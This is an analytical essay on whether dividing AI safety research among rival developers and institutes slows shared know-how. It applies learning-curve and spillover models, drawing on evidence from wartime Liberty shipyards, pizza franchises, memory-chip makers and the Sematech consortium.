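# Does splitting AI safety research across groups slow shared know-how?

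## The question, and how a learning curve can answer it

AI safety research is technical work on making advanced AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that reduce bad behaviour, and design the monitoring and security that surround a system in use. Nobody directs this work as a whole. Each of the companies that train the most capable models (*developers*) runs its own safety teams, and these companies compete for customers and staff. Government institutes, non-profits and universities do much of the rest. A *group* here means any one of these separately run teams. The alternative would be a *single coordinated effort*, meaning one organisation, or several under common direction, in which every team can use what any team has learned.

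In 2021 several senior staff left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. People who had worked on the same problems at one company now worked on them at two, with separate code and models and commercial reasons to keep their work private. If the same researchers do as much safety work after such a split as they would have done together, does the field learn less from it?

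### What people expect from a split

A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, raised a version of this question in *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two*. The contributor's main worry was that two rival companies would rush towards transformative AI and neglect their own safety work. But the post also lists considerations that complicate this worry. One is that splitting a company probably lowers the total output of the people in it, as in the extreme case where every employee works alone. The size of the loss would depend on the company and on where the split runs. The contributor also guessed that rivalry speeds up straightforward engineering and slows down lucky discoveries, and expected that somebody had already studied both points empirically, which people have, though mostly in factories.

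The pessimistic expectation is that separate groups repeat one another's work because they don't know what the others have tried, and withhold results because a rival could use them. The LessWrong contributor thought that a split would end openness about capabilities research sooner, and counted this as a possible benefit because it would slow everyone else down. For safety research, the same secrecy is harmful. A safety result that depends on details of an unreleased model tends to be kept private along with the model.

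Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge the Western companies' attempts at artificial general intelligence (AGI), takes a more hopeful view of rivalry. Competing projects have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish technical safety work to look more responsible than their competitors. They also have reasons to build safer systems, at least where customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would end the race, but it would also remove these incentives and leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. Forethought also expects that a merged project would be more bureaucratic and might innovate less.

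Forethought labels the note rough, and its tentative conclusion against a merger rests on the danger of concentrated power and hardly at all on how fast researchers learn. The note gives reasons why rivals might publish, but no count of what they have published. The wish to look responsible also favors publishing some results over others. A company gains little credit by describing an evaluation that failed for dull technical reasons, even if reading about it would have saved another group weeks.

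In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched an "AI Safety Project" that would pool safety research, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would recruit leading researchers, give them computing power, engineers and access to developers' models, and benefit from "tighter information flows". Safety is also a public good, which everyone enjoys but no one company has enough reason to pay for, so a joint project could increase the amount of research as well as coordinate it better.

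Ho and colleagues worry most that a joint project could draw safety researchers away from the developers. Safety research may go best close to where models are built, because people there come to understand the training process and the resulting systems. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, so that a researcher keeps a post at a developer while working for the project.

Access to the models is harder to arrange. Developers have reason to refuse it, because participants might copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or learn enough to reproduce it. Outsiders can evaluate a model, or attack it to find its weaknesses, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model. For research that needs more access, Ho and colleagues propose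 restricting membership and siloing information within the project. That would reassure developers, but siloing would also prevent some of the sharing that the project was meant to allow. A merger can give researchers more contact with each other but less access to the models they study, and Ho and colleagues left open whether the project would be the best way to make progress.

### Know-how on paper and in people

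*Know-how* is knowledge of how to do a task well, including whatever nobody has written down. Once a group releases its papers, code or test questions, other groups can quickly download them. Unwritten know-how spreads when people change groups or work side by side for long enough.

The Systems Thinker's *Managing Organizational Learning Cycles* says that databases hold a small fraction of what people know, and that most organisations keep no back-up of the rest. This is a management magazine's judgement, not a measurement. Software research may record more of its knowledge than most trades do, since so much of it exists as code from the start. But a code repository still leaves out a good deal. Someone who has run a test for dangerous abilities fifty times may know which failures come from the model and which from a broken tool, how long to let a run continue before giving up on it, and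 which of the documented settings matter. Very little of this would get into a paper, and most of it would not interest a reviewer.

According to *The Link between Individual and Organizational Learning*, organisations ultimately learn through their individual members. If so, a person who changes jobs can take learning out of one organisation and into another. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Managing Knowledge in Organizations*, Argote, McEvily and Reagans (2003) distinguish between how organisations create, retain and transfer knowledge. The studies of transfer they introduce include one on networks between firms and another on employees who change jobs.

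This distinction helps with the Anthropic case. When the founders left, they took years of OpenAI's unwritten know-how with them, and OpenAI lost the use of it except where remaining colleagues knew the same things. Their move was a very effective way to transfer a lot of know-how at once. The harm from division, if there is any, lies in what each company has since learned that the other has not.

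### The learning curve

To say how large that cost might be, one needs some relation between experience and performance. Manufacturing has supplied the best-known one. In 1936 T. P. Wright published evidence that the cost of producing an airframe fell as cumulative output rose. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other industries, and the usual formula for it is

cost = A · X^(−b)

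where X is cumulative experience (the number of aircraft built so far, say), A is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. This is the *learning curve*.

The exponent b is hard to picture, so people usually quote the *learning rate*, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative experience doubles. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20 per cent, b is about 0.32, and if the first job takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The learning rate stays constant, but progress looks fast at first and slow later because each doubling requires as much new experience as all the previous experience combined.

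Learning rates vary widely between industries and even between plants of the same company. Twenty per cent is a reasonable middle value, and *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that average for memory chips.

A learning curve can also track measures other than money. *Learning by Doing* (2012), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes an analysis by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson of a car assembly plant where each tenfold increase in cumulative production halved the average defect rate. That is a fall of about 19 per cent per doubling, close to the figure for chips. In safety research, the measure might be the hours it takes to run an evaluation to a given standard, or the share of dangerous behaviours that the evaluation misses.

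Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright did not describe his own results as a learning curve. The name can mislead because costs can also fall when a firm buys better machines or runs longer production batches, and a falling cost curve does not separate these effects from anything the workers learned.

Experience also does not turn into know-how by itself. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traces the learning curve in chip factories to deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs, not to production volume alone. Some of what engineers learned applied only to the setting where they had developed a process, so it was lost when the process moved. A safety method that one developer has tuned to its own models could well be less effective on another's for the same reason.

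Experience also wears off. People resign, projects stop for half a year, a procedure falls out of use and nobody remembers why it had that odd extra step. This is *forgetting*, and Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found it to be rapid. Cumulative output, the usual X, significantly overstated how long learning persisted. A common repair is to replace X by a stock of know-how that shrinks a little in each period:

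stock now = λ · (stock one period ago) + new experience

Here λ is the fraction of know-how that survives from one year to the next. If a group keeps 80 per cent of its know-how each year (λ = 0.8) and adds 10 units of experience a year, its stock climbs towards 50 units and levels off there, because the fifth it loses each year is then equal to the 10 units it adds.

Forgetting is a reason both for and against dividing a field. A small group may depend on two or three people and can lose a whole line of work when they leave. But know-how that exists in several groups can survive the collapse of one of them, and a researcher who moves between safety teams takes know-how from the first to the second. The field permanently loses know-how only when people leave safety research altogether, or when teams disband without passing their work on.

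### Four groups and one body of experience

The formula as it stands describes one organisation. To describe several, it needs a measure of how much each learns from the rest. The *spillover share*, written θ, is how much a unit of another group's experience teaches a group, as a fraction of what a unit of its own teaches. At θ = 0 groups learn nothing from each other. At θ = 1 another group's work is as instructive as one's own. A group's effective experience is then

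effective experience = own experience + θ · (everyone else's experience)

and this takes the place of X in the learning curve.

Suppose four groups divide a total experience of X equally and share nothing, so each has X/4 to learn from. A single coordinated effort would have all of X, which is two doublings more. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, each doubling cuts cost to 0.8 of its previous level, so two doublings cut it to 0.64. The separate groups' cost is therefore 1/0.64 times that of the single effort, or 56 per cent higher.

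If θ is one third, the value Irwin and Klenow measured among chip makers, each group has its own X/4 plus a third of the other 3X/4, which comes to X/2. That is one doubling short of X, so its costs are 25 per cent higher. At θ = 1, each group has X/4 + 3X/4 = X, and the gap disappears. The table adds intermediate values and repeats the calculation for ten equal groups.

| Spillover share θ | Effective experience of each of four groups | Extra cost against a single effort, four groups | Extra cost, ten groups |
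|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 X | 56% | 110% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 X | 44% | 71% |
| 1/3 | 0.50 X | 25% | 34% |
| 2/3 | 0.75 X | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | X | 0% | 0% |

The first increases in sharing help the most. With four groups, raising θ from 0 to 1/3 doubles each group's effective experience, and doubling it again requires raising θ all the way to 1. So a field that publishes only part of what it learns may already have avoided much of the loss. With n equal groups, each has an effective experience of X · (1 + (n − 1)θ)/n, which approaches θX as n grows. At θ = 1/3 the extra cost therefore never exceeds about 42 per cent, however many groups there are, while at θ = 0 it grows without limit as n increases.

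An extra cost of 25 per cent looks more serious when expressed as time. Four groups at θ = 1/3 need twice as much total experience as a single effort to reach any given level of skill. If the field does a steady amount of work each year, they take six years to reach the level a single effort would have reached in three. If the field's cumulative experience doubles every year, they stay one year behind.

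Real groups differ in size. If one group holds half the total experience and three others hold a sixth each, again at θ = 1/3, the large group's costs are 14 per cent above those of a single effort and the small groups' costs are about 30 per cent above. Without any sharing, the figures would be 25 and 78 per cent. The small groups therefore gain far more from sharing than the large one does, and the large one has the most to disclose.

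A split like OpenAI's differs from all this because both sides start with the same experience. Suppose the company has 100 units of experience when it splits, and both halves keep all of it but share nothing afterwards. When they have added another 100 units between them, each has 150, where an undivided company would have 200, and their costs are about 10 per cent higher. By the time they have added 900 units since the split, the gap is 21 per cent. It approaches 25 per cent, the effect of one doubling of experience, as the shared experience becomes a smaller part of the total. The assumption that both halves keep everything is generous, because a person with unwritten knowledge can work for only one of them.

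The comparison has so far assumed that every team in the single effort learns everything that any other team learns, but real organisations fall short of this. In *Organizational Learning Curves*, Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991) studied a manufacturing plant as it went from one shift to two. Much of the first shift's knowledge carried over to the second, but not all, and once both were running, only part of what one learned reached the other, even though they shared a plant and an employer. If the four teams of a merged safety effort passed on 80 per cent of their experience to each other (an invented figure), each would have an effective experience of 0.85 X, and the penalty for four separate groups at θ = 1/3 would drop from 25 to 19 per cent. The penalty depends on how much better know-how travels inside an organisation than between organisations, and the siloing that Ho and colleagues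 would accept for security reasons narrows that difference further.

These percentages depend on the learning rate. With a rate of 10 per cent instead of 20, costs for four groups at θ = 1/3 are 11 per cent higher than for a single effort; with a rate of 30 per cent, they are 43 per cent higher. Both the learning rate and the spillover share in the main example come from chip factories, and either could be different in safety research.

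### What the formula leaves out

The total amount of work, X, is the same in every comparison above, but in practice it would probably depend on how the field is organised. Rivalry could push developers to neglect safety, as the LessWrong contributor feared, or to spend more on it to attract staff and prepare for regulation, which the same post mentions. A well-funded common project could bring in researchers who would otherwise work on something else. Any of these effects could matter more than a 25 per cent difference in cost.

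The formula also assumes that coordination takes no time. Teams under common direction have to agree on tools and priorities, wait for approvals and attend one another's meetings. If a single effort spent a fifth of its hours on this, every job would take 25 per cent more paid time, enough to cancel its advantage over four groups at θ = 1/3. Separate groups have overheads too. Each needs its own computing systems and managers, and sharing takes effort because someone has to write up the results and make the code usable by outsiders.

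The formula also counts a unit of experience the same whether four groups have tried four different methods or all tried the same one. But variety is valuable when nobody knows which method will work, and experiments on group problem-solving suggest that people who share everything at once can settle too early on a mediocre solution. When θ is high, one team's wrong finding also spreads to everybody, unless someone outside has the independence and the motive to check it. The rivals Forethought describes would provide that check by scrutinising each other's systems.

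A learning curve is a fair description of repeated work, such as running an established evaluation on a new model, which has much in common with building one more aircraft to the same design. It does not fit discovery, such as working out for the first time how to detect that a model is concealing its aims, because ten failed attempts may teach the eleventh team a lot or nothing. Once a group has published a discovery in usable form, other groups can skip the search, and θ for that piece of knowledge is close to 1. If the group keeps the discovery to itself, θ is 0 until someone else finds it again. Averaging over such cases could give a figure of one third, but that figure would describe hardly any of them, and a field could raise the average quickly just by publishing a few important results.

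## Wartime shipyards that built the same ship

Measuring how much separate organisations learn from one another requires records from several of them doing the same job at the same time. American merchant shipbuilding in the Second World War comes close to this. The United States needed cargo ships faster than German submarines could sink them, so the Maritime Commission, the federal agency in charge, ordered one plain design, the Liberty ship, from yards on the Atlantic, Pacific and Gulf coasts. The naval architects Gibbs & Cox adapted the design from a British tramp steamer and drew up working plans for all the yards. Sixteen to eighteen yards, depending on whether one counts neighbouring yards under the same management separately, delivered about 2,700 Liberty ships between 1941 and 1945. The biggest yards built more than 300 each, while one at Vancouver, Washington, built ten and then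 switched to other vessels.

The early ships each took more than a million hours of labour, and by 1944 many yards were building them in fewer than half a million. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut, gives a much larger fall, around eightfold, which probably compares the slowest early ships with the fastest late ones. Even a halving was very fast compared with the wider economy. Output per hour across the American economy grew by about 2.4 per cent a year between 1909 and 1961, a rate that takes 29 years to double it.

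Every yard worked from the same plans, so differences in hours per ship are better evidence of differences in know-how than they would be in an industry where each firm has its own product. The yards also had little commercial reason to hide what they knew, since the government bought everything they could build. If they still learned little from each other, the main reason was probably that know-how is hard to transfer, and AI developers also have to deal with secrecy. However, a safety team can download another team's code, while shipyards had no comparable way to get another yard's method of welding a deck section.

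### Help at the start, and little afterwards

For their 1990 study of how learning persists and spreads, Argote, Beckman and Epple used monthly records from the Liberty yards. They related the tonnage a yard built in a month to the hours worked, the number of shipways in use (the berths where hulls take shape) and the yard's stock of know-how:

log(tonnage) = constant + α · log(hours) + β · log(shipways) + γ · log(stock)

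The coefficient γ measures how much more a yard produces from the same hours and berths as it gains experience. The three researchers also estimated λ, the share of know-how that survives from one month to the next, at well below 1. César Hidalgo, whose summary kingcnut quotes, puts the rate of forgetting in the study at 15 to 25 per cent a month. At 25 per cent, a yard that stopped building for a year would restart with 3 per cent of its know-how.

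Argote and colleagues then looked at whether knowledge passed between yards, both when a yard opened and while it was building ships. Yards that began production later were more productive from the outset than the first yards had been. But once a yard was in production, it gained nothing detectable from what the others learned afterward.

There are good practical reasons for such a pattern. A yard opening in 1942 could start from plans that others had corrected, copy a layout that worked, and hire managers and foremen who had built the ship before. The industrialist Henry Kaiser ran several yards on the Pacific coast and could send experienced people to each new one. Once the yard opened, those people were busy meeting its delivery dates. The problems they solved next were also more local, such as which crane was holding up which berth. A better layout also helps most before a yard has poured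 its concrete. Managers at a working yard might agree that the layout was better and still find that they would lose too many weeks adopting it.

Some of the late starters' advantage may have come from better equipment rather than know-how. Newer yards could install it from the first day, and a count of shipways would miss most of that difference. The finding of no later transfer also calls for caution, because a yard's own experience and that of other yards both rose month after month. Their effects are therefore hard to tell apart, and a weak transfer effect could easily go unnoticed.

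Anthropic's founding still resembles this pattern. If the shipyards are any guide, Anthropic may never again get as much know-how from OpenAI as its founders brought with them, unless people keep moving between the two companies or their safety teams find another regular way to share methods.

### Many small lessons

A decade later, Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, studied wartime shipbuilding again, using new data on several types of ship. They found that spillovers between yards were a significant source of productivity growth and may have contributed more than the yards' own experience. Yet their estimates of θ, the spillover share, were small.

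These results are compatible because the other yards together have far more experience than any single yard. Suppose sixteen yards have equal experience and θ is 0.1 (a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple). For every unit of experience a yard has, the other fifteen have fifteen units in total, which are worth 1.5 units of its own. The yard therefore learns more from the others combined than from itself, even though it learns only a tenth as much from a ship built at another yard as from one of its own. With sixteen equal yards, this is true whenever θ exceeds one fifteenth, or about 0.07.

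Even so, when θ is small, most of the loss from dividing the work remains. With a learning rate of 20 per cent and no sharing at all, sixteen equal groups would need 144 per cent more hours per ship than a single coordinated effort with the same total experience. At θ = 0.1 they would need 82 per cent more, which is much better but still a large loss. Thornton and Thompson's results thus support the claims that separate groups learn a lot from each other and that they would learn much faster together.

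Their results differ from those of Argote and colleagues partly, I think one can say with some confidence, because small effects need good data.

A θ of 0.1 or less would be easy to miss in monthly totals for one kind of ship. Data on several kinds help to separate a yard's own experience from that of other yards. For example, a yard that switched from Liberty ships to tankers stopped adding to its own Liberty experience while other yards went on adding to theirs. Both studies found that a yard learned very little from each additional ship built at another yard, but they reached different conclusions about whether it learned anything significant from all those ships combined.

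Thornton and Thompson see their results as good news for economic policy. Economists worry that a company will invest too little in learning if its rivals benefit for free. If θ is small, no single rival gains much, so the company has less reason to hold back. The wartime yards are a weak test of this because they weren't competing for customers. The same reasoning supports publishing AI safety research. A group that releases a method may give each competitor only a slight advantage, while dozens of other groups together may gain more from it than the group itself did.

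Separate yards also had a benefit that the formula doesn't include. Because many managements were building the same design, the Maritime Commission could compare them, find out which were slow and ask why. With a single giant yard, there would have been nothing to compare, and its managers could have mistaken a mediocre method for the best available.

### New equipment and cracked hulls

All these estimates attribute the fall in hours to learning, after allowing for whatever else the researchers could measure. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) found two other causes. First, the yards kept investing after they opened, and earlier studies had missed much of that investment. A welder with a bigger crane and a covered assembly area gets more done in an hour even without learning anything. Second, the yards gained part of their speed at the expense of sound construction.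 Thompson showed this using records of the serious cracks that some Liberty ships developed in their welded hulls.

Both causes reduce the role of learning, but neither eliminates it. In a later review, Thompson (2012) extended the doubt to learning curves in general. He accepted that unit costs fall as cumulative output rises, and called this one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but he thought researchers had too little direct evidence to attribute it to organisational learning. Wright had offered three explanations for his aircraft figures, and only one was unambiguously about organisational learning, because the other two also fit ordinary economies of scale.

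If the true learning rate is lower than the raw figures imply, dividing a field does less harm than they suggest. A group that is behind can also make up for some of its missing experience by buying better equipment, such as a better crane for a shipyard or more computing power for AI safety research. This doesn't help a university team that can't afford the computing power.

The cracked hulls matter more for safety research than for most other work. A team that evaluates dangerous abilities in half the time may have become more skilled, or it may have dropped the slow checks that used to catch rare failures, and hours per evaluation would fall equally in both cases. Ship buyers eventually found out about bad welds because hulls cracked at sea, but a careless evaluation can go unnoticed for much longer, especially if no other group repeats it.

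### Did the shipbuilders forget?

The high rates of forgetting have not held up well. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used original documents in the National Archives to make new estimates that control for changes in the mix of products. He concluded that the yards had forgotten far less than earlier work reported, and possibly nothing. Hidalgo, summarising Thompson, gives the rate as 3 to 6 per cent a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its know-how in about a year. That is true only at the upper end of the range, and Hidalgo omits Thompson's remark that the rate may well be zero.

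The rate strongly affects how quickly a split does harm. Suppose a company has existed long enough for its know-how to level off, with each month's learning just replacing what it forgets. It then splits into two halves. Each starts with everything the company knew and does half the work, and they share nothing with each other. The table shows how much higher their costs are after a year than if the company had not split, assuming a learning rate of 20 per cent.

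| Forgetting per month | Know-how left after a year without work | Extra cost one year after an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 69% | 5% |
| 6% | 48% | 10% |
| 15% | 14% | 20% |
| 25% | 3% | 24% |

In every row the extra cost eventually approaches 25 per cent. With rapid forgetting it gets close within a year, because the two halves have lost almost all the experience they shared. With slow forgetting, that experience keeps the extra cost lower for several years. People judging a split such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore need to know how fast safety teams forget, which nobody seems to have measured.

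The other main body of evidence comes from aircraft makers, and researchers disagree about that too. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, whose unit costs rose again after production slowed. He found that a model with forgetting fitted the data much better than the simple learning curve, which requires unit costs to fall steadily with cumulative production.

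*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a plainer explanation from Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and knew how its MD-80 assembly line ran. They and Kleiner first looked at costs around labour strikes, when an organisation should be most likely to forget. Costs at both companies rose slightly just before and after a strike, then soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had kept the line running during the strikes, so the company stayed in practice even though its ordinary workers did not.

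The three economists then built a model of production that included strikes, shortages of parts, and aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may demand a spare part that the factory has to take from an unfinished plane. The model closely matched the MD-80's actual costs without assuming any organisational forgetting. The result for Lockheed is less certain, because the economists had no figures for parts shortages there and used a substitute measure. They concluded that forgetting was probably much less important than earlier work had claimed, though they did not rule it out.

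Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013) had better records than most for *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*. They studied an overseas factory of an American maker of high-technology components, using ten years of weekly data as well as surveys, interviews and some time on the production floor. They found no evidence that know-how decayed. Epple and another member of the team, Linda Argote, were two of the three researchers behind the original shipyard estimate, so the finding did not come from critics of that work.

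Egelman and colleagues also note that output can fall when workers move to a different product and apply habits from the old one where they don't belong. A researcher who ignores the change of product will mistake this drop for forgetting. Egelman and colleagues add that studies of other organisations have found substantial forgetting in some and little or none in others. A safety group that runs its evaluations every month probably faces little risk of forgetting. A group that drops a line of work for a year may forget more, because it has no supervisors who kept the work going.

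### Two shifts under one roof

Even a single organisation does not share all its know-how. In the plant where Epple and colleagues found only partial transfer between two shifts, both shifts used the same machines. If all the plant's know-how had been in its technology, each shift would have benefited fully from whatever the other learned. Some of it must therefore have been in each shift's people and routines, and that part did not pass automatically to the other shift.

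Two shifts are about as close as two groups can be, and they have no reason to keep secrets. If θ is below 1 between them, it would probably also be below 1 between the teams of a merged AI safety project spread over several cities.

At the components factory that Egelman and colleagues studied, sharing also depended on how alike the work was. Productivity rose when the factory made several generations of its main product side by side, because people carried lessons from the older generations to the newer ones. The researchers found no significant transfer between the main product and the factory's other, quite different products, even though one company made them all in the same place. Making many small variations for individual buyers lowered productivity. Similarly, two teams at different companies might learn a good deal from each other if they test successive versions of a chatbot for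 the same dangerous ability, while an interpretability team and a security team in one building might learn almost nothing from each other's daily work.

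## Pizza franchises and chip makers: learning from other owners

In a fast-food franchise, independent owners, called franchisees, pay a parent company for the right to sell its products under its name. They all follow the company's recipes and procedures, and many run several stores. Two stores a few miles apart may therefore do identical work for different owners. If a store learns from some of its neighbours and not from others, ownership is a likely reason.

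Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, studied 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania using weekly data over a year and a half. The stores belonged to one chain but had ten different owners. The unit cost of production, roughly what a store spent to make a pizza, fell significantly as stores gained experience. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner. The researchers found no such benefit from stores with other owners, even though all 36 were in the same region.

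Phone calls, meetings and personal acquaintance probably explain much of the difference. An owner with four stores sees the costs of all four, calls the manager whose costs are high and brings the managers together now and then. Once the managers know each other, one who has found a quicker way to prepare for Friday evening can tell the others without writing it down. Managers who work for other owners don't attend these meetings, so they are less likely to hear about it.

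Stores also forgot quickly, which makes these contacts more important, because a lesson has to reach the next store while somebody at the first one still remembers it. Research on service organisations has not convincingly shown that staff turnover, the obvious explanation, causes the loss. The estimated rate of forgetting also warrants some caution, because later work on the shipyards found that much of the apparent forgetting there had other causes.

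All 36 stores had the parent company's methods from the start, so what failed to spread between owners was only what people learned on top of them. The parent's contribution could be large. *The dynamic value of hierarchy* (Knott, 2001) compared establishments that left a franchise with others that stayed, and found that those that left drifted from the standard routine and failed to adopt innovations. A franchise's central office keeps revising the common method, but small improvements that never reach the office stay with one owner. Published AI safety research could work similarly, with papers taking the place of the franchise manual.

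Common ownership doesn't always spread know-how. *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience*, a study of restaurant failures in Texas, reports that pizza restaurants survived better if their owners already had experience nearby when they opened, but that owners' experience from far away did not help. Some of what an owner knows may be about local customers and staff, and some may be hard to teach from a distance. A developer that buys a safety team in another city shouldn't count on its old and new teams learning from each other just because they share an employer.

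Some manufacturers work hard to make know-how easy to transfer between their own sites. According to *Knowledge Transfer in Organizations*, Intel has followed a rule of "copy exactly", under which a new plant replicates an existing one down to the colour of the paint. Engineers then don't have to work out which differences between two plants matter. Chip makers also learn quite a lot from their rivals, even though rival companies have no reason to build identical plants.

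### Memory chips from 1974 to 1992

The chips are dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory of a computer. One maker's chip is nearly interchangeable with another's, so the price is about the same worldwide. Early in the life of a new type, as much as 90 per cent of output may be defective, and with experience this can fall below 10 per cent. Makers learn mostly by finding out why chips fail and adjusting the process.

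Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments from 32 companies for seven generations of chip, from the 4K, which stored about four thousand bits, to the 16M, which stored about sixteen million. They had no data on any company's costs and inferred them from prices and market shares. If each company chooses its output in the light of what its rivals produce, then

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

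where 1.8 means that a price cut of 1 per cent raises total sales by about 1.8 per cent. A company with 18 per cent of the market has costs equal to 90 per cent of the price, while for a company that has the market to itself the figure is 44 per cent. The price of a new chip therefore falls as competitors arrive, even if nobody learns anything, and the formula keeps this effect apart from learning. "Cost" here already allows for the future savings that today's production will bring, since a company may accept a loss on early chips for the sake of the practice.

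The two economists then let experience from each source count for a different amount:

effective experience = own output + θ(home) · (other output in the same country) + θ(abroad) · (output in other countries)

θ(home) averaged 0.28 and θ(abroad) 0.32, so a company learned a little over three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's, whether the rival was at home or abroad. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, so a company still learned more from its rivals' total output than from its own, as in the shipyards.

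The one-third figure is less certain than it looks. When Irwin and Klenow first estimated the model in the form they considered most natural, their estimates of learning rates were reasonably precise, but their estimates of spillovers were not. For the 256K chip, θ was above 2, which would mean that a firm learned more than twice as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, and the margin of error was larger than the estimate itself. They got more precise estimates by assuming a simpler relation between cost and experience. They point out that if the original form is correct, the simpler version overstates spillovers and understates learning.

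The estimates also depend on how strongly buyers are assumed to respond to price. With 1.4 in place of 1.8, the spillover shares fall to about 0.2, and with 2.2 they rise to between 0.35 and 0.40. For the four equal groups in the earlier example, this range implies extra costs of roughly 23 to 34 per cent, against 25 per cent at θ = 1/3. Adding a steady time trend, to remove improvement that would have happened over time anyway, left most results unchanged but almost eliminated the estimated learning for the 1M chip. Makers of that chip may have learned very little, or output may have grown so steadily that no method could separate learning from the time trend.

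Other studies of chips partly agree. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found significant spillovers among makers of EPROMs, chips that keep their contents without power, though companies still learned mostly from their own production. They seemed to learn about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* looked at DRAMs again and found smaller learning effects after accounting for the several products each company makes.

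### Across borders, and from one chip to the next

For most of the chips, Irwin and Klenow could reject the hypothesis that learning flowed only from American companies to Japanese ones. They could not reject, for any of the chips, the hypothesis that it flowed equally in both directions. This surprised people at the time, because American officials and economists had worried that Japanese chip makers learned from American ones and gave nothing back, since Japan restricted foreign investment and its companies were reluctant to license production methods. Irwin and Klenow also found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster than others. A government that subsidises its own chip makers therefore partly pays for what foreign rivals learn.

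Much less knowledge passed from one generation of chip to the next. Experience with the old chip made a real difference to the cost of the new one in only two of seven cases. Seven companies that had never made DRAM entered the market with the 64K chip, while five left. Gruber, however, found that learning across generations was pervasive for EPROMs.

If know-how does expire with each generation, a company that has fallen behind can hope to start nearly level on the next product. But when a company splits in two, expiry acts like rapid forgetting, so the halves face the full disadvantage of working apart early. Chip makers changed generations every three to five years, and AI safety teams have to adapt their methods to new models far more often. How much know-how survives the change probably depends on the method. A way of organising an evaluation may last for years, but prompts that exposed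 one model's weaknesses may be useless on the next one.

### How chip makers may have learned from rivals

Irwin and Klenow measured how much knowledge spread between companies but could not tell how. The usual explanation is that engineers carried it with them when they changed jobs. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed jobs often and also talked to friends at other companies. Fewer people changed employers in Japan, but knowledge also spread through NTT, the state-owned telephone company, which passed chip designs and production technology to several manufacturers.

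Job changes can hardly explain all of this learning. Engineers presumably moved between two Californian companies much more often than between California and Tokyo, so if they carried most of the know-how, companies should have learned more from domestic rivals than from foreign ones, but they didn't. A good part of the know-how must have spread in some way that distance didn't hinder much, and equipment suppliers are a plausible route. A firm that makes etching machines hears about a fault from one customer, redesigns the part and sells the improved machine to everybody. Chip makers in several countries then get better yields because one of them found a problem, without anyone having to disclose a secret. In the statistics, this would look much like learning from a rival.

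A rival can also buy a chip, take it apart and study the circuit. This reveals a good deal about the design but much less about the temperatures and cleaning steps that made the chip work, which accounted for most of what the maker had learned. Patents and conference papers have a similar weakness, since engineers can describe a device fully without saying how they reduced the defect rate. Still, either source can save a competitor from pursuing a bad idea.

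Irwin and Klenow found no sign that partners in joint production ventures learned more from each other than from outsiders, though their estimates were too rough to rule it out. They also warn that some spillovers may be trades, since an engineer who explains a fix to a friend at another company may expect a favour in return. Where know-how is traded, a group with nothing to offer gets little of it, and in AI safety that could well be a new university team.

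### Sematech

In 1987, fourteen American chip companies that had lost much of the world market to Japan set up a research consortium called Sematech (short for semiconductor manufacturing technology) with help from the US government. The government paid just under half of Sematech's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members contributed 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff at the laboratory in Austin, Texas, for stays of between six and thirty months.

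Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked how this affected members' own research budgets. A consortium could raise total spending by committing companies to pay for more of the research that benefits their rivals, if they normally neglect it. It could also reduce total spending by doing the common research once, if companies normally repeat each other's work.

An example from their model shows how large the fall could be. Fourteen members of equal size each contribute 1 per cent of sales and the government matches the total, so the common research is worth 28 per cent of one member's sales. If a tenth of this research fully replaces work a member would have done itself, the member can cut its own research by 2.8 per cent of sales. After paying its dues, it spends 1.8 per cent of sales less than before. A member saves money as long as more than one twenty-eighth of the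 common research replaces its own, so it can benefit even when most of that research is irrelevant to it.

Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993. Research spending rose in both groups after 1987, but members' spending rose less. After allowing for lasting differences between companies, their age and industry-wide events, membership was associated with research spending, including dues, that was lower by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. They estimated the saving at about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending. In the equal-member model, a reduction of 1.4 points means that about 9 per cent of the joint research replaced work that each member would otherwise have paid for.

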